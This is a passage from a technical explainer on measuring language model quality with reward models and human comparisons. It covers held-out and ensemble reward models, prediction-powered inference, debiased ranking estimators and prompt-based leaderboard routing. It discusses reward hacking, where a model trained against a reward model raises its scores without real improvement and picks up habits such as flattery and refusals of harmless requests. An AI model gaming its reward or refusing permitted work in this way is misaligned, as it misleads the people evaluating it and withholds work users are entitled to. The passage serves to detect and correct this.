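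*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports similar declines at high KL divergence for direct preference optimization, even though that method doesn't use a separate reward model.

### Why a fast-rising average is weak evidence

The average reward rises slowly in training if the reward model gives similar scores to the language model's different responses to the same prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance of these scores. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time, however accurate the reward model is.

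One experiment trained Pythia-2.8B against several reward models and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth for quality. One of the reward models ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave them similar scores, with a variance of 0.11. Another ranked only 66% of pairs of the language model's own responses correctly, but its scores had a variance of 0.63. Training against the less accurate one improved true quality faster. Across the runs, variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in average reward after one pass through the data, and at 0.83 with the rise in true quality.

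Average reward can rise quickly just because the reward model's scores are spread out. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models, putting their scores on a common scale so that differences in units wouldn't affect the comparison. RM-Gemma-2B's scores had the largest variance for every starting language model, and it produced the largest rise in average reward. True quality didn't rise to match, because RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate.

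### A reward model kept out of training

The simplest remedy is to score the new version of A with a reward model that wasn't used to train it. Lambert describes a 2022 example in which researchers split their human choices in half and trained one reward model on each half. They used one to train a language model and the other only to test it. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the training reward model stopped carrying over to the test one.

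A held-out reward model removes only the errors it doesn't share with the first reward model. Suppose half the error variance in the best-of-16 case is common to both, perhaps because both learned from annotators who like confident answers. The kept response's score of 2.50 then consists of 1.25 quality, 0.62 shared error and 0.62 error specific to the first reward model. The held-out reward model gives it an average of 1.87, which is closer to the true quality of 1.25 but still 50% too high.

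The company may not know which reward model A's developer used. Picking a different public one isn't enough if both were trained on the same dataset, so the company should also ask about the training data. A reward model also stops being held out once someone uses it to choose among training runs or checkpoints (copies of the language model saved at different stages of training), because its errors then influence which copy is kept.

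### Ensembles

Another remedy is to train or select against the average of several reward models. If J reward models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J),

as Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out. With ρ = 0.5, four reward models reduce the variance as much as 1.6 independent ones would, and no number of them can do better than 2. For the best-of-16 case, this gives the following averages.

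| Reward models averaged | Score of the kept response | Quality | Shared error | Separate error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Unlimited | 2.16 | 1.44 | 0.72 | 0 |

Quality improves, but the shared error grows slightly because fewer other errors now affect selection. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove the corresponding result for training. As the ensemble grows, the outcome approaches that of training on the reward models' common average, including any bias they share. Eisenstein and colleagues observed this in practice and called it herding.

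Disagreement between ensemble members is a poor warning sign. If every member overrates confident responses by the same amount, the differences between their scores don't change. Afrin and Shihab prove that the members' scores alone aren't enough to tell whether confident responses are overrated in this way or are really better. Telling which is true requires outside evidence of quality.

One test used five evaluators to pick the best of 32 answers to each school mathematics problem. Picking by their average score gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than picking by a single evaluator's score (interval 0.3 to 5.8), and the average overstated the quality of the picked answers less. The language model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the result may not hold for more accurate models.

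*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes combining reward models more cautiously, by taking the lowest score or by subtracting a penalty when the scores vary a lot. In Afrin and Shihab's test, neither kind of rule clearly picked correct answers more often than the plain average did.

### Human comparisons at several checkpoints

People make errors too, but their errors don't come from the reward model, so the best check is to have them judge the language model as training proceeds. The developer saves, say, five checkpoints, has each respond to the same new prompts from the task, and shows judges each response next to the starting language model's. If the average reward rises from one checkpoint to the next but the share of comparisons the checkpoint wins doesn't, the higher reward hasn't brought any improvement that those judges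 can see.

With 400 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so small declines will go unnoticed. When two checkpoints have similar win rates, comparing their responses directly is more precise than comparing each with the starting language model. The judges can also miss the same errors the original annotators missed, such as a query silently dropping customers.

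Fresh choices can also be used to train a new reward model, and the language model can then be trained further against it. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a total distance d into k such rounds would raise the final gold score by βd log k. In the invented reinforcement learning example, four rounds would raise the gold score at d = 4.5 from 1.79 to about 4.3. This estimate is surely too optimistic, because it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and relies on the formula at short distances, where the formula is least reliable. New reward models also wouldn't prevent the ordinary selection of independent errors, so the new average reward would still be too high.

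### Signs that the average has come apart from quality

Direct comparisons with other evidence are the most informative:

- The average reward keeps rising, but the human win rate or a held-out reward model's average has levelled off.
- People prefer the new version to the old one less often than the reward model predicts.
- Results that a program can check, such as whether a query returns the right rows, get worse or stay flat.

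Other signs are reasons to look more closely, but don't prove that anything is wrong:

- Typical scores are higher than almost any that the starting language model's responses received, so the reward model is probably extrapolating.
- The KL divergence is much larger than in earlier runs with the same method. Lambert notes that this can also indicate a bug.
- Responses become more alike or pick up odd habits. Lambert's examples from early chat models include stock openings such as "Certainly!", repetition, flattery, constant apologies and refusals of harmless requests, such as how to kill a Linux process.
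- The members of an ensemble disagree more about the new responses than about the old ones.

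## Correcting the average with a small set of human choices

The company can use a few hundred human choices to measure whether a reward model overrates A and by how much, then subtract that error from the reward model's predictions. The predicted win rate is the simplest to correct. The average reward is harder because people choose between responses rather than score them on the reward model's scale.

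### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the method for scientists who have many machine predictions and few real measurements. In this case the prediction for prompt i is f_i = σ(r(x_i, y_A) − r(x_i, y_B)), the chance that people prefer A's response. The measurement Y_i is 1 if a person did prefer it and 0 if not. The company computes f_i on N prompts that nobody has judged and on n others that people have judged. The corrected win rate is

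(1/N) Σ_unjudged f_i − (1/n) Σ_judged (f_i − Y_i).

The first term is the predicted win rate and the second is the reward model's average error.

If both sets of prompts are random samples of the task, the predictions have the same mean E[f] in both. The expected value of the estimate is then

E[f] − (E[f] − E[Y]) = E[Y],

which is the true win rate. The derivation doesn't assume that the predictions are any good. Even a reward model that got most preferences backwards would leave the estimate right on average, though noisy. However, the reward model must not have learned from the n human choices. If it had, its errors on those prompts would probably be smaller than on the rest, and the correction would be too small.

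Suppose the reward model predicts a 60% win rate for A on 2,000 prompts. On 200 other prompts, it predicts 59%, but people prefer A's response on only 52%. The reward model overestimates A's win rate on these prompts by 7 points on average, so subtracting 7 points from 60% gives a corrected estimate of 53%. This is a point higher than the 52% from human choices alone because the 200 judged prompts seem to have been slightly unfavourable to A.

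The standard error is √(s_f²/N + s_e²/n), where s_f is the standard deviation of the predictions and s_e that of the errors f_i − Y_i. With s_f = 0.20 and s_e = 0.45, this gives

√(0.20²/2,000 + 0.45²/200) = 0.032.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | 60% | 0.004 | 59% to 61% |
| Human choices alone | 52% | 0.035 | 45% to 59% |
| Corrected predictions | 53% | 0.032 | 47% to 59% |

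The first interval is narrow only because it ignores the reward model's errors. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023), by a separate group, found that prediction-powered intervals contain the true value as often as they should. It also found that intervals that treat predictions as measurements do so only if the prediction model exactly matches the true average outcome, which is unrealistic.

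### Why the gain is small here

In the example, combining 200 human choices with the reward model gives an estimate about as precise as 242 human choices alone would. Scoring more prompts with the reward model would hardly help, because 98% of the remaining variance comes from the errors on the prompts that humans judged.

Those errors are large because a prediction is a probability and a choice is 0 or 1. If the reward model correctly gives A a 60% chance, its error is still either −0.4 or 0.6. When the probabilities are exactly right, the variance of the errors is the variance of the choices minus the variance of the predictions. The correction therefore saves a lot of human work only if the predictions are accurate and often close to 0 or 1.

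| Predictions | s_f | s_e | Human choices saved, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0% |
| The example above | 0.20 | 0.45 | 19% |
| The four SQL prompts, if exactly right | 0.31 | 0.39 | 39% |
| Half 5% and half 95%, exactly right | 0.45 | 0.22 | 81% |

Some scientific measurements are close to the case in the last row of the table. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues needed 189 human labels to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms when they also used a computer vision system's predictions, and 449 when they used human labels alone.

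Human preferences are less predictable. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) applies essentially the same correction to win rates between language models. It shows that, with plenty of scored prompts, the correction reduces the number of human choices needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between predictions and choices. The table gives the paper's averages over pairs of language models with at least 100 human judgements.

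| Source of predictions | Saved on Chatbot Arena | Saved on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GRM-2B | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| GRM-2B, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |

All but GPT-4 are reward models. The researchers fine-tuned two of them on existing human choices, leaving out every comparison that involved the language model under evaluation. Without the correction, even the best fine-tuned reward model predicted win rates badly. The savings measured in repeated trials closely matched the squared correlations, so a company can estimate its saving from a small pilot.

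Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider tasks where each response is either right or wrong. They prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the language model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many responses the judge scores. In their experiments, larger reductions were rare and occurred only when the strongest language models judged much weaker ones.

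### How many human choices to buy

The company can plan its labelling budget with the same formula. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of detecting A's lead if the true win rate is 53%. As in the earlier calculation for average reward, the standard error must be the size of the lead divided by 2.8, here 0.03/2.8 = 0.0107. Human choices alone would take

0.25 / 0.0107² ≈ 2,180.

If the reward model also scores 20,000 unjudged prompts, the number falls to

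0.45² / (0.0107² − 0.20²/20,000) ≈ 1,800.

At five minutes per judgement, the correction saves analysts about 32 hours, but the company still needs nearly 1,800 judgements to settle such a close contest.

### When the reward model is poor

The plain correction can do harm. If the predictions vary as much as before but have nothing to do with people's choices, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.54, and the standard error is 0.038 instead of 0.035. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, multiply every prediction in the formula by a weight λ. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, because the two terms with predictions still cancel on average. At λ = 0 it uses only the human choices, and at λ = 1 it is the plain correction. The weight that minimises the variance is

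λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) Var(f)].

In the example, λ is 0.99, so the weight changes almost nothing. The weight matters more when the reward model is overconfident, perhaps because its developers trained it for too long. Its predictions then vary too much, and a λ below 1 shrinks them. The company has to estimate λ from the same human choices, which introduces a slight bias, but Zhou and colleagues found that bias negligible in their tests.

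The weight λ also protects a company whose candidate was trained against the reward model. The reward model's predictions may then be only weakly related to which responses people prefer. If so, λ falls towards 0, and the estimate remains valid but the company no longer saves on human choices.

### The debiased estimator

Frauen and colleagues extend the correction to the mean Bradley-Terry score, the Borda score and rank centrality, the three ranking targets introduced earlier. Each target is an average of F(p(x)) over the task's prompts, where p(x) is the set of probabilities that people prefer one language model to another on prompt x, and F turns those probabilities into scores. With two models, A and B, p is the probability that people prefer A. F(p) = p then gives A's win rate, and F(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) gives A's average lead in log-odds.

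1. **Estimate the probabilities.** The company splits its human choices into parts. For each part, it trains a classifier on the other parts and uses it to predict the probabilities, so that no choice affects its own prediction. The reward model's prediction can be one of the classifier's inputs. A useful reward model makes the classifier more accurate, and the classifier should learn to ignore a useless one.

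2. **Compute the plug-in estimate.** This is the average of F(p̂(x)) over all prompts, where p̂ is the estimated probability. Any bias in p̂ passes through F into the average. Suppose people are evenly split on a prompt but p̂ is 0.7. The true log-odds are 0, while the plug-in value is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85.

3. **Add the correction term.** For each judged prompt, the estimator adds

   F′(p̂) · (Y − p̂) / π(x),

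   where π(x) is the probability that the prompt was selected for judging. The derivative F′ measures how much a small error in p̂ changes the score. In the example it is 1/(0.7 × 0.3) = 4.76, so the average correction is 4.76 × (0.5 − 0.7) = −0.95. The corrected value is −0.10, much closer to 0 than 0.85 was.

4. **Compute the interval.** The standard error comes from the variation of the corrected values across prompts, with 0 as the correction for prompts nobody judged.

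For the win rate, F′ is 1 and the method is nearly the same as prediction-powered inference. For log-odds, the example shows that the correction leaves an error roughly proportional to the square of the error in p̂, so the classifier must get closer to the true probabilities as data accumulate. A fixed, biased reward model is therefore enough for the win rate but not for log-odds.

The average log-odds is also much noisier to correct than the win rate. On the first SQL prompt, the predicted probability that a person prefers A's query is 98.2%, so F′ is 57. If the person prefers B's query, the correction is −56 before dividing by π. Even if the predicted probabilities are exactly right, correcting with 200 human choices gives a standard error of at least 0.30 on A's lead of 0.25 in average log-odds. The same choices give a standard error of 2.8 points on the win rate, which is 5.3 points below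 50%. This is another reason to prefer the win rate as a target when human choices are scarce.

#### Which prompts people should judge

Dividing by π(x) lets the company judge some kinds of prompts at a higher rate than others without biasing the average. Suppose a task has 1,000 lookups and 1,000 joins, and analysts judge 50 of the lookups and 200 of the joins. The reward model overrates A by 3 points on lookups and by 15 on joins. The unweighted average error on the judged prompts is 12.6 points, but the average over the whole task is 9. Dividing by π(x) makes each judged lookup count for 20 prompts and each judged join for 5, so the weighted average is 9.

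Frauen and colleagues derive the selection probabilities that make the estimate most precise for a given budget. With two candidates, they are proportional to

√(F′(p)² · p(1 − p) / cost),

with a minimum probability for every prompt. For the win rate, this favours prompts on which people disagree. The last three SQL prompts would each be judged about 3.3 times as often as the first. For log-odds the preference reverses, and the first prompt gets 3.3 times the probability of each of the others, because a small error there changes the score so much. In both cases, a comparison that costs four times as much gets half the probability.

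#### What the experiments found

Frauen and colleagues tested the estimator on synthetic data, where they knew the true scores. These are the results with 1,000 samples, averaged over 100 runs.

| Target | Error, plug-in | Error, corrected | Coverage, plug-in | Coverage, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda score | 0.38 | 0.15 | 17% | 94% |
| Mean Bradley-Terry score | 0.62 | 0.25 | 9% | 90% |
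| Rank centrality | 0.52 | 0.27 | 12% | 91% |

Coverage is the share of runs in which the 95% intervals contained the true values. Even with 3,000 samples, the plug-in intervals had coverage of 15% or less for all three targets. The corrected intervals had much higher coverage, although for the mean Bradley-Terry score it was a little below 95% at every sample size and fell to 85% with 2,000 samples.

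The evidence for choosing prompts with the derived rule rather than at random is weaker. The rule reduced the squared error by 8% for the Borda score, 4% for the mean Bradley-Terry score and 15% for rank centrality, but each reduction was smaller than its uncertainty.

On the Chatbot Arena votes, the plug-in and corrected scores were similar, but the plug-in intervals had almost no width. There are no true scores to compare them with, so this test illustrates the plug-in method's false precision but doesn't measure the error in its scores.

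### Choices collected adaptively

Leaderboards often use earlier votes to decide which language models to compare next, and may concentrate on close contests or new models. Sargent, Sun and colleagues adapt the correction to votes collected this way in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (November 2026). To show how scarce votes still are, they note that in October 2026 the interval for the rank of the top language model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard ran from 1 to 29.

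The PP-Rank method divides each human contribution by the probability that the platform would choose that pair at that moment, given the data collected so far. Without this step, the pairs with the most votes have the most influence on the scores. If the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit perfectly, a different sampling rule can then produce a different ranking, however many votes there are. PP-Rank can also give each pair of language models its own λ, since a judge may be reliable for one pair and not for another.

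The main experiment used ten language models' responses to real prompts. Each trial had 10,000 comparisons with simulated human choices and 30,000 prompts that only an ensemble of language model judges had assessed. The table gives, for each of three rules for choosing pairs, the lowest coverage of 90% intervals among all 45 pairs of models. Each rule chose a pair at random 10% of the time.

| Method | Mostly the top five | Arena's 2024 rule | A variant of Arena's 2025 rule |
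|---|---|---|---|
| Judges only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Human choices, unweighted | 40% | 88% | 72% |
| *PPI++* | 0% | 86% | 17% |
| Human choices, weighted | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| PP-Rank | 88% | 87% | 88% |

The ordinary correction works under the 2024 rule because that rule samples the pairs almost evenly. Under the other rules, it fails badly unless weighted. When most comparisons were among the top five, PP-Rank's squared error was 36% lower than that of weighted human choices alone, and its intervals were 19% narrower. In a separate test, the researchers established which language model was best in 38% of trials with random sampling, 52% with sampling aimed at that question, and 74% when they added PP-Rank.

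A reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, made the "human" choices in these experiments, and it always chooses the same way between the same two responses. Real people are less consistent, so the 36% is probably higher than it would be with real human choices. It is well above the 6% to 12% that Zhou and colleagues found for off-the-shelf evaluators using real human choices.

A good judge can also let a platform compare expensive language models less often. In a fully synthetic test with real prices, PP-Rank cut costs by 53% at equal precision when the judge knew the true probabilities, by 14% with a mediocre judge and by 0.2% with a useless one. But human sampling can't stop altogether. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the probability of showing people a pair falls to zero, no well-behaved estimator of that pair's win rate can keep improving at the usual rate, because human choices about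 other pairs don't reveal the judge's error on this one.

### What the correction needs

Human choices can correct a win rate only if they come from the same task. An error measured on travel questions can't correct a win rate on SQL, and neither can a general belief about the reward model's biases. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for length on news summaries, where longer summaries also tended to get higher human scores. The judge identified 52% of the best summaries without the correction and 43% with it.

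The correction requires that queries be chosen for human judgement at random or by a known sampling rule. If analysts report only the queries that fail, a query's chance of being judged depends on its result, and weighting based on the prompt alone cannot remove the bias. Very small probabilities of being judged make the estimate imprecise even when the company knows them, as do large weights on rare types of prompt.

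The method needs people who can judge the responses, because it corrects the reward model towards whatever they prefer. If analysts only read the queries and overlook the missing customers, the corrected win rate will be an unbiased estimate of a mistaken preference. The company can instead use the method to correct the analysts' judgements. Dorner and colleagues note that their analysis covers any cheap source of judgements, including crowdworkers whom experts correct. The analysts' quick readings of 2,000 pairs of queries could serve as the predictions, and a database specialist could supply the measurements by running 200 other pairs.

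## Predicting a language model's score from the prompt alone

Every method so far needs responses to score or judge. Generating and evaluating them takes too long if the company has dozens of tasks or wants to send each request to the language model that will handle it best. Two kinds of predictor need only the prompt. Expected reward prediction estimates the mean reward a language model would get on a prompt, and Prompt-to-Leaderboard estimates which language model people would prefer.

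### Expected reward prediction

Hasanaliyev and colleagues train one small predictor for each combination of language model and reward model.

1. They drew 4,000 prompts from a public training set, 1,000 each from coding, mathematics, instruction following and general chat. They used half for training and half for testing.
2. The language model wrote 32 responses to each prompt at temperature 1.
3. The reward model scored the responses, and the mean of the 32 scores became the prompt's target.
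4. An off-the-shelf embedding model turned each prompt x into a list of 1,024 numbers, v(x).
5. Ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights, gave the weights w of the prediction w·v(x).

To estimate the average reward on a task, a company would average the predictions over the task's prompts. Because the predictor is linear,

(1/n) Σ_i w·v(x_i) = w·v̄,

where v̄ is the average embedding. More prompts make v̄ more precise, but they can't correct an error in w.

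The researchers tested five language models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Gemma 1 families with three Bradley-Terry reward models. They report R², the share of the variation between prompts that the predictor explains. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a predictor that gives every prompt the average score, and negative for anything worse. The table gives the range over the five language models.

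| Prompts | OpenAssistant-RM | GRM-2B-RM | InternLM-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.22 to 0.44 |
| Coding | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.51 to 0.61 | 0.17 to 0.36 |
| Mathematics | 0.19 to 0.34 | −0.21 to 0.18 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Instruction following | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.09 to 0.19 | −0.14 to 0.06 |
| General chat | 0.39 to 0.49 | 0.24 to 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

The R² values for all prompts partly reflect the ability to tell a coding prompt from a mathematics prompt. With GRM-2B-RM and the smaller Llama, R² was 0.45 overall but −0.21 within mathematics. This reward model's scores for mathematics fall in a narrow range, so errors there hardly affect the overall R². For a company with a single task, the row closest to that task is more informative than the overall one.

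### A target that the comparisons don't determine

Hasanaliyev and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry model leaves the mean reward on a prompt formally undetermined, because adding a constant to every reward on that prompt doesn't change the preference probabilities. The mean reward might therefore not have been learnable. They offer explanations for why it is, such as refusals scoring low on every prompt, but describe these as speculation. They suggest studying which reward models have a learnable mean reward, and perhaps training reward models to have one.

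An offset can also be predictable but meaningless. The reward model that Demir and colleagues tested scored the same text higher under "male" prompts than under "female" ones, and a linear predictor could easily learn that pattern. So a high R² doesn't prove that scores on different prompts are measured from the same zero.

A predictor can also have a high R² without being useful for identifying the better language model. In the scores that Fradkin and colleagues broke down, 44% of the variance came from differences between prompts that affected all language models equally, and 24% came from some language models doing better on particular prompts. A predictor that captured all of the 44% and none of the 24% would have an R² of about 0.65 (44/68). That is higher than any R² in the table, but the predictor would be useless for choosing between A and B on a given prompt.

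Comparisons between language models escape the offset problem if both predictors learn from the same prompts. Ridge regression multiplies the list of targets by a matrix M that depends only on the training prompts. If R_A and R_B are the two lists of targets and c is the list of prompt offsets, then

w_A − w_B = M(R_A + c) − M(R_B + c) = M(R_A − R_B).

The offsets cancel exactly, however large they are, because A's predictor and B's learned from the same prompts. If the prompts had been different, part of the offsets would remain in the difference.

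### Routing prompts with predicted rewards

The best evidence that the predictions can distinguish between language models comes from routing, where a program sends each prompt to one of several language models.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues first predicted which of two language models would write the higher-scoring response. Subtracting one model's predicted reward from the other's did as well as a classifier trained on that pair. Comparing five language models takes five reward predictors or ten pairwise classifiers, and comparing 20 takes 20 predictors or 190 classifiers.

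Their router then sends prompt x to the language model with the highest value of

predicted reward − λ · cost,

where cost is proportional to the number of parameters and λ sets how much the company minds paying. They measured regret, the gap between the mean reward of the chosen language model and that of the best one for the prompt.

One baseline shuffled the router's choices among the prompts, so each language model got as many prompts as before. If the predictors had learned only which prompts generally score well, shuffling would have made no difference. The router beat this baseline with all three reward models. It also beat sending every prompt to one language model, and it matched Zooter, a more complex router that predicts all the language models' chances at once.

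A stronger baseline sent each prompt to the language model with the best results in that prompt's category on the training data. The router did better than this baseline with two of the reward models. With GRM-2B-RM, a single language model was best on most of the prompts in some categories, so the baseline had slightly lower regret at one point, but at a higher cost.

The same reward models supplied the training targets and measured the regret, so these results don't show that people would prefer the router's choices. Another test used no reward models and instead gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The router came close to the category baseline without knowing the categories. Unlike a Bradley-Terry reward, this reward has a meaningful zero, and the router's prediction is the probability of a correct answer.

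### Prompt-to-Leaderboard

Frick and colleagues leave out the reward model and learn directly from votes. They train a network that reads a prompt z and outputs a score for every language model on the leaderboard. The predicted probability that people prefer B to A is

σ(θ(z)_B − θ(z)_A).

The score depends on the prompt and on which language model is responding, but not on the response. This is in effect Zermelo's version of the rule with a separate leaderboard for every prompt.

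The network is trained with the same loss as a reward model, but it isn't given the responses that the voters compared. It therefore learns how often a language model wins on similar prompts, averaged over the responses the model might write. Applying σ to the difference between two mean rewards doesn't give exactly this win rate, for the reasons given in the discussion of win rates.

Networks trained on up to 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes, covering 130 language models, predicted scores better as the number of votes and the size of the network increased. The improvement roughly followed a power law.

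Language models can be ranked on a task by combining the predicted votes for its prompts into one leaderboard. In categories with plenty of real votes, 100 to 250 prompts were enough for the combined leaderboard to settle close to the one computed from those votes. A company could therefore rank models on SQL with a few hundred of its own prompts, instead of waiting for thousands of votes.

The SQL ranking would be based on few SQL votes, though. At 0.6% of prompts, SQL would account for about 9,000 of 1.5 million votes, or roughly 140 appearances per language model. The network's predictions for SQL would therefore also depend on votes from other kinds of prompts, and averaging those predictions over more SQL prompts won't remove an error they share.

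#### The router on Chatbot Arena

In January 2025, a router based on Prompt-to-Leaderboard took first place on Chatbot Arena. This is stronger evidence than the regret figures for expected reward prediction, because people voted on fresh responses without knowing which system had produced them. However, the voters and prompts were similar to those in the training data. A router can also take first place by choosing a strong model for each prompt, even if its scores for weaker models are inaccurate.

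Frick and colleagues also tested routing on LiveBench, a benchmark whose answers a program can check. A router that had learned only which language models appeal to voters would have no advantage there.

Arena's *Introducing Max* describes Max, a later router built on more than five million votes. Max ranked first on the overall leaderboard, with a score of 1500, and first in coding and mathematics. A version that also takes speed into account scored 1495 and began responding more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best language model. On several fixed benchmarks, Max scored about the same as the top language models. Routing based on votes may therefore improve voter ratings more than accuracy on questions with known answers, although Arena did not tune Max for those benchmarks.

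### Giving the scores an absolute meaning

Adding the same number to every language model's score on a prompt doesn't change Prompt-to-Leaderboard's predictions, so these scores also have a free offset. Arena's visitors can vote for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and Frick and colleagues remove the offset in a "grounded" variant that uses this fourth kind of vote.

Write φ for e^θ, and let η be a number of at least 1 that the network predicts from the prompt. The probabilities are

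- A wins: φ_A / (φ_A + ηφ_B + 1)
- B wins: φ_B / (φ_B + ηφ_A + 1)
- both bad: 1 / (1 + φ_A + φ_B)
- tie: whatever remains.

The 1 in each denominator acts as an extra competitor with a fixed score of 0, much like the phantom option Sparrow's developers used. With η = 2, the formulas give the following.

| Scores of A and B | A wins | B wins | Tie | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 32% | 32% | 30% | 6% |
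| 0 and 0 | 25% | 25% | 17% | 33% |
| −2 and −2 | 10% | 10% | 2% | 79% |

The ordinary Bradley-Terry rule predicts 50% in all three rows. In the grounded version, a low score on a prompt means voters often reject the response, so a company can learn that no candidate is good enough for a task.

The meaning of a score of 0 depends on the voters' standards, which change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of language models whose versions stayed fixed. The share of "both bad" votes averaged 17.1% overall, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The rise also appeared when they compared each voter only with their own earlier votes, and controlling for prompt type barely changed it. The stronger language model's share of the decisive votes had no trend in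 2024.

In 14 pairs of language models with many votes in both years, the "both bad" share rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. For two equally strong models, this rise lowers both scores under the grounded formula from 1.00 to 0.50, even though neither model changed. A model that was on the site only in 2023 would therefore score too high relative to one added in 2024.

The drift affects nearly all language models alike, so it can be measured and removed. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's shift from other language models' pairs and subtracted it, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A platform could therefore keep a few unchanged language models in circulation as a reference.

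Arena's older rating method treated a tie as evidence that two language models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that ties depend more on the prompt. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while the gap between two language models' ratings made almost no difference. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes by 0.5% to 3%, even though those votes included ties. This supports letting η vary with the prompt, as the grounded variant does.

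### How certain a ranking for one type of prompt is

Prompt-to-Leaderboard ranks the language models for any prompt, even when the votes aren't enough to tell which is better. Avelar Menendez and colleagues use a simpler model that lets them calculate the uncertainty. In this model, each language model's score is a base value plus a weighted sum of a few features of the prompt, such as its length or whether it involves code.

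For a given type of prompt, one language model is clearly ahead of another if the confidence interval for the difference between their scores excludes zero. A language model can then rank anywhere below those clearly ahead of it and above those clearly behind it. For example, if two out of ten language models are clearly ahead of a given one and three are clearly behind it, it can rank anywhere from 3rd to 7th.

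They applied this to about 140,000 Arena votes and ten language models, with ten tags for the type of prompt. Most ranges were wide. On prompts tagged only as code, Qwen-Max came first, but its range was 1 to 4, and three others had ranges that included first place. On mathematics, six of the ten could have been first. Grok-4 was the clearest winner, with a range that included no rank but first on prompts tagged only for specificity.

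These are 100 separate 95% ranges, so up to about five could miss the true rank by chance. They are also calculated assuming that tag effects are additive. Grok-4 ranked fifth on code alone and first on domain knowledge alone, but when the researchers combined six tags to represent complex coding, it ranked last with a range of just 10. That may be right, but the range doesn't account for possible interactions between tags.

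In the earlier comparison by prompt length, GPT-4-1106 clearly ranked first for prompts of up to about 240 tokens. For prompts longer than 1,127 tokens, each of the five language models could have ranked anywhere from first to fifth. A company with prompts that long would do better to choose a model on price or speed, or to collect its own comparisons.

### When a new language model appears

Suppose a developer releases language model C. To measure C's average reward on SQL, the company has C respond to SQL prompts and scores the responses.

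Expected reward prediction needs more responses at first. With the settings that Hasanaliyev and colleagues used, C writes 32 responses to each of 2,000 training prompts, or 64,000 in all. The company then fits one more linear predictor without changing the others. With the same number of responses, it could measure C's average reward directly on about 100 tasks with 625 prompts each. The predictor therefore makes sense for routing or for many tasks, but not for a single task.

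Prompt-to-Leaderboard can't score language model C until people have voted on C's responses and the network has been retrained. According to NVIDIA, training a production-scale version took four days on one of its GB200 NVL72 systems. The method of Avelar Menendez and colleagues also needs votes, and those votes must link C to the other language models through a chain of comparisons.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *V₀*, present a predictor that doesn't need retraining for a new language model. It needs only a list of prompts the model has already tried, with a record of which it got right, to estimate the model's chance of success on a new prompt. They tested the predictor on three language models during training, measuring how well it separated prompts the model would get right from those it would get wrong (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). On the first pass through the data, it scored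 0.88 to 0.89, compared with 0.64 to 0.73 for a conventional predictor that had to keep learning alongside the language model.

Part of the training uses a Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of prompts, one solved and one not. This loss leaves an arbitrary offset for each language model rather than for each prompt, so Zhang and colleagues add a second loss that fits the success probabilities directly. The second loss can remove the offset because a correct answer has the same value on every prompt. Replacing the correctness labels with Bradley-Terry rewards would reintroduce an arbitrary offset for each prompt.

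*RouteProfile* (2026) adds a new language model to an already trained router using only public information about the model. One of its measures is the share of all prompts that the router sends to the new model and that the model answers correctly. Used alone, this measure would favour a router that sends every prompt to the new model.

### Choosing between the three routes

| | Average reward | Expected reward prediction | Prompt-to-Leaderboard |
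|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the responses being evaluated | Yes | No | No |
| Human data | Choices used to train the reward model | The same choices | Votes on the language models themselves |
| Needed for a new language model | Scored responses to the task's prompts | Scored responses to the training prompts, one regression | Votes, then retraining |
| Biases of the reward model | Yes | Yes | No |
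| Inflated by training against the reward model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Flaws that people overlook | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Free prompt offset | Yes | Yes | Yes, except in the grounded variant |

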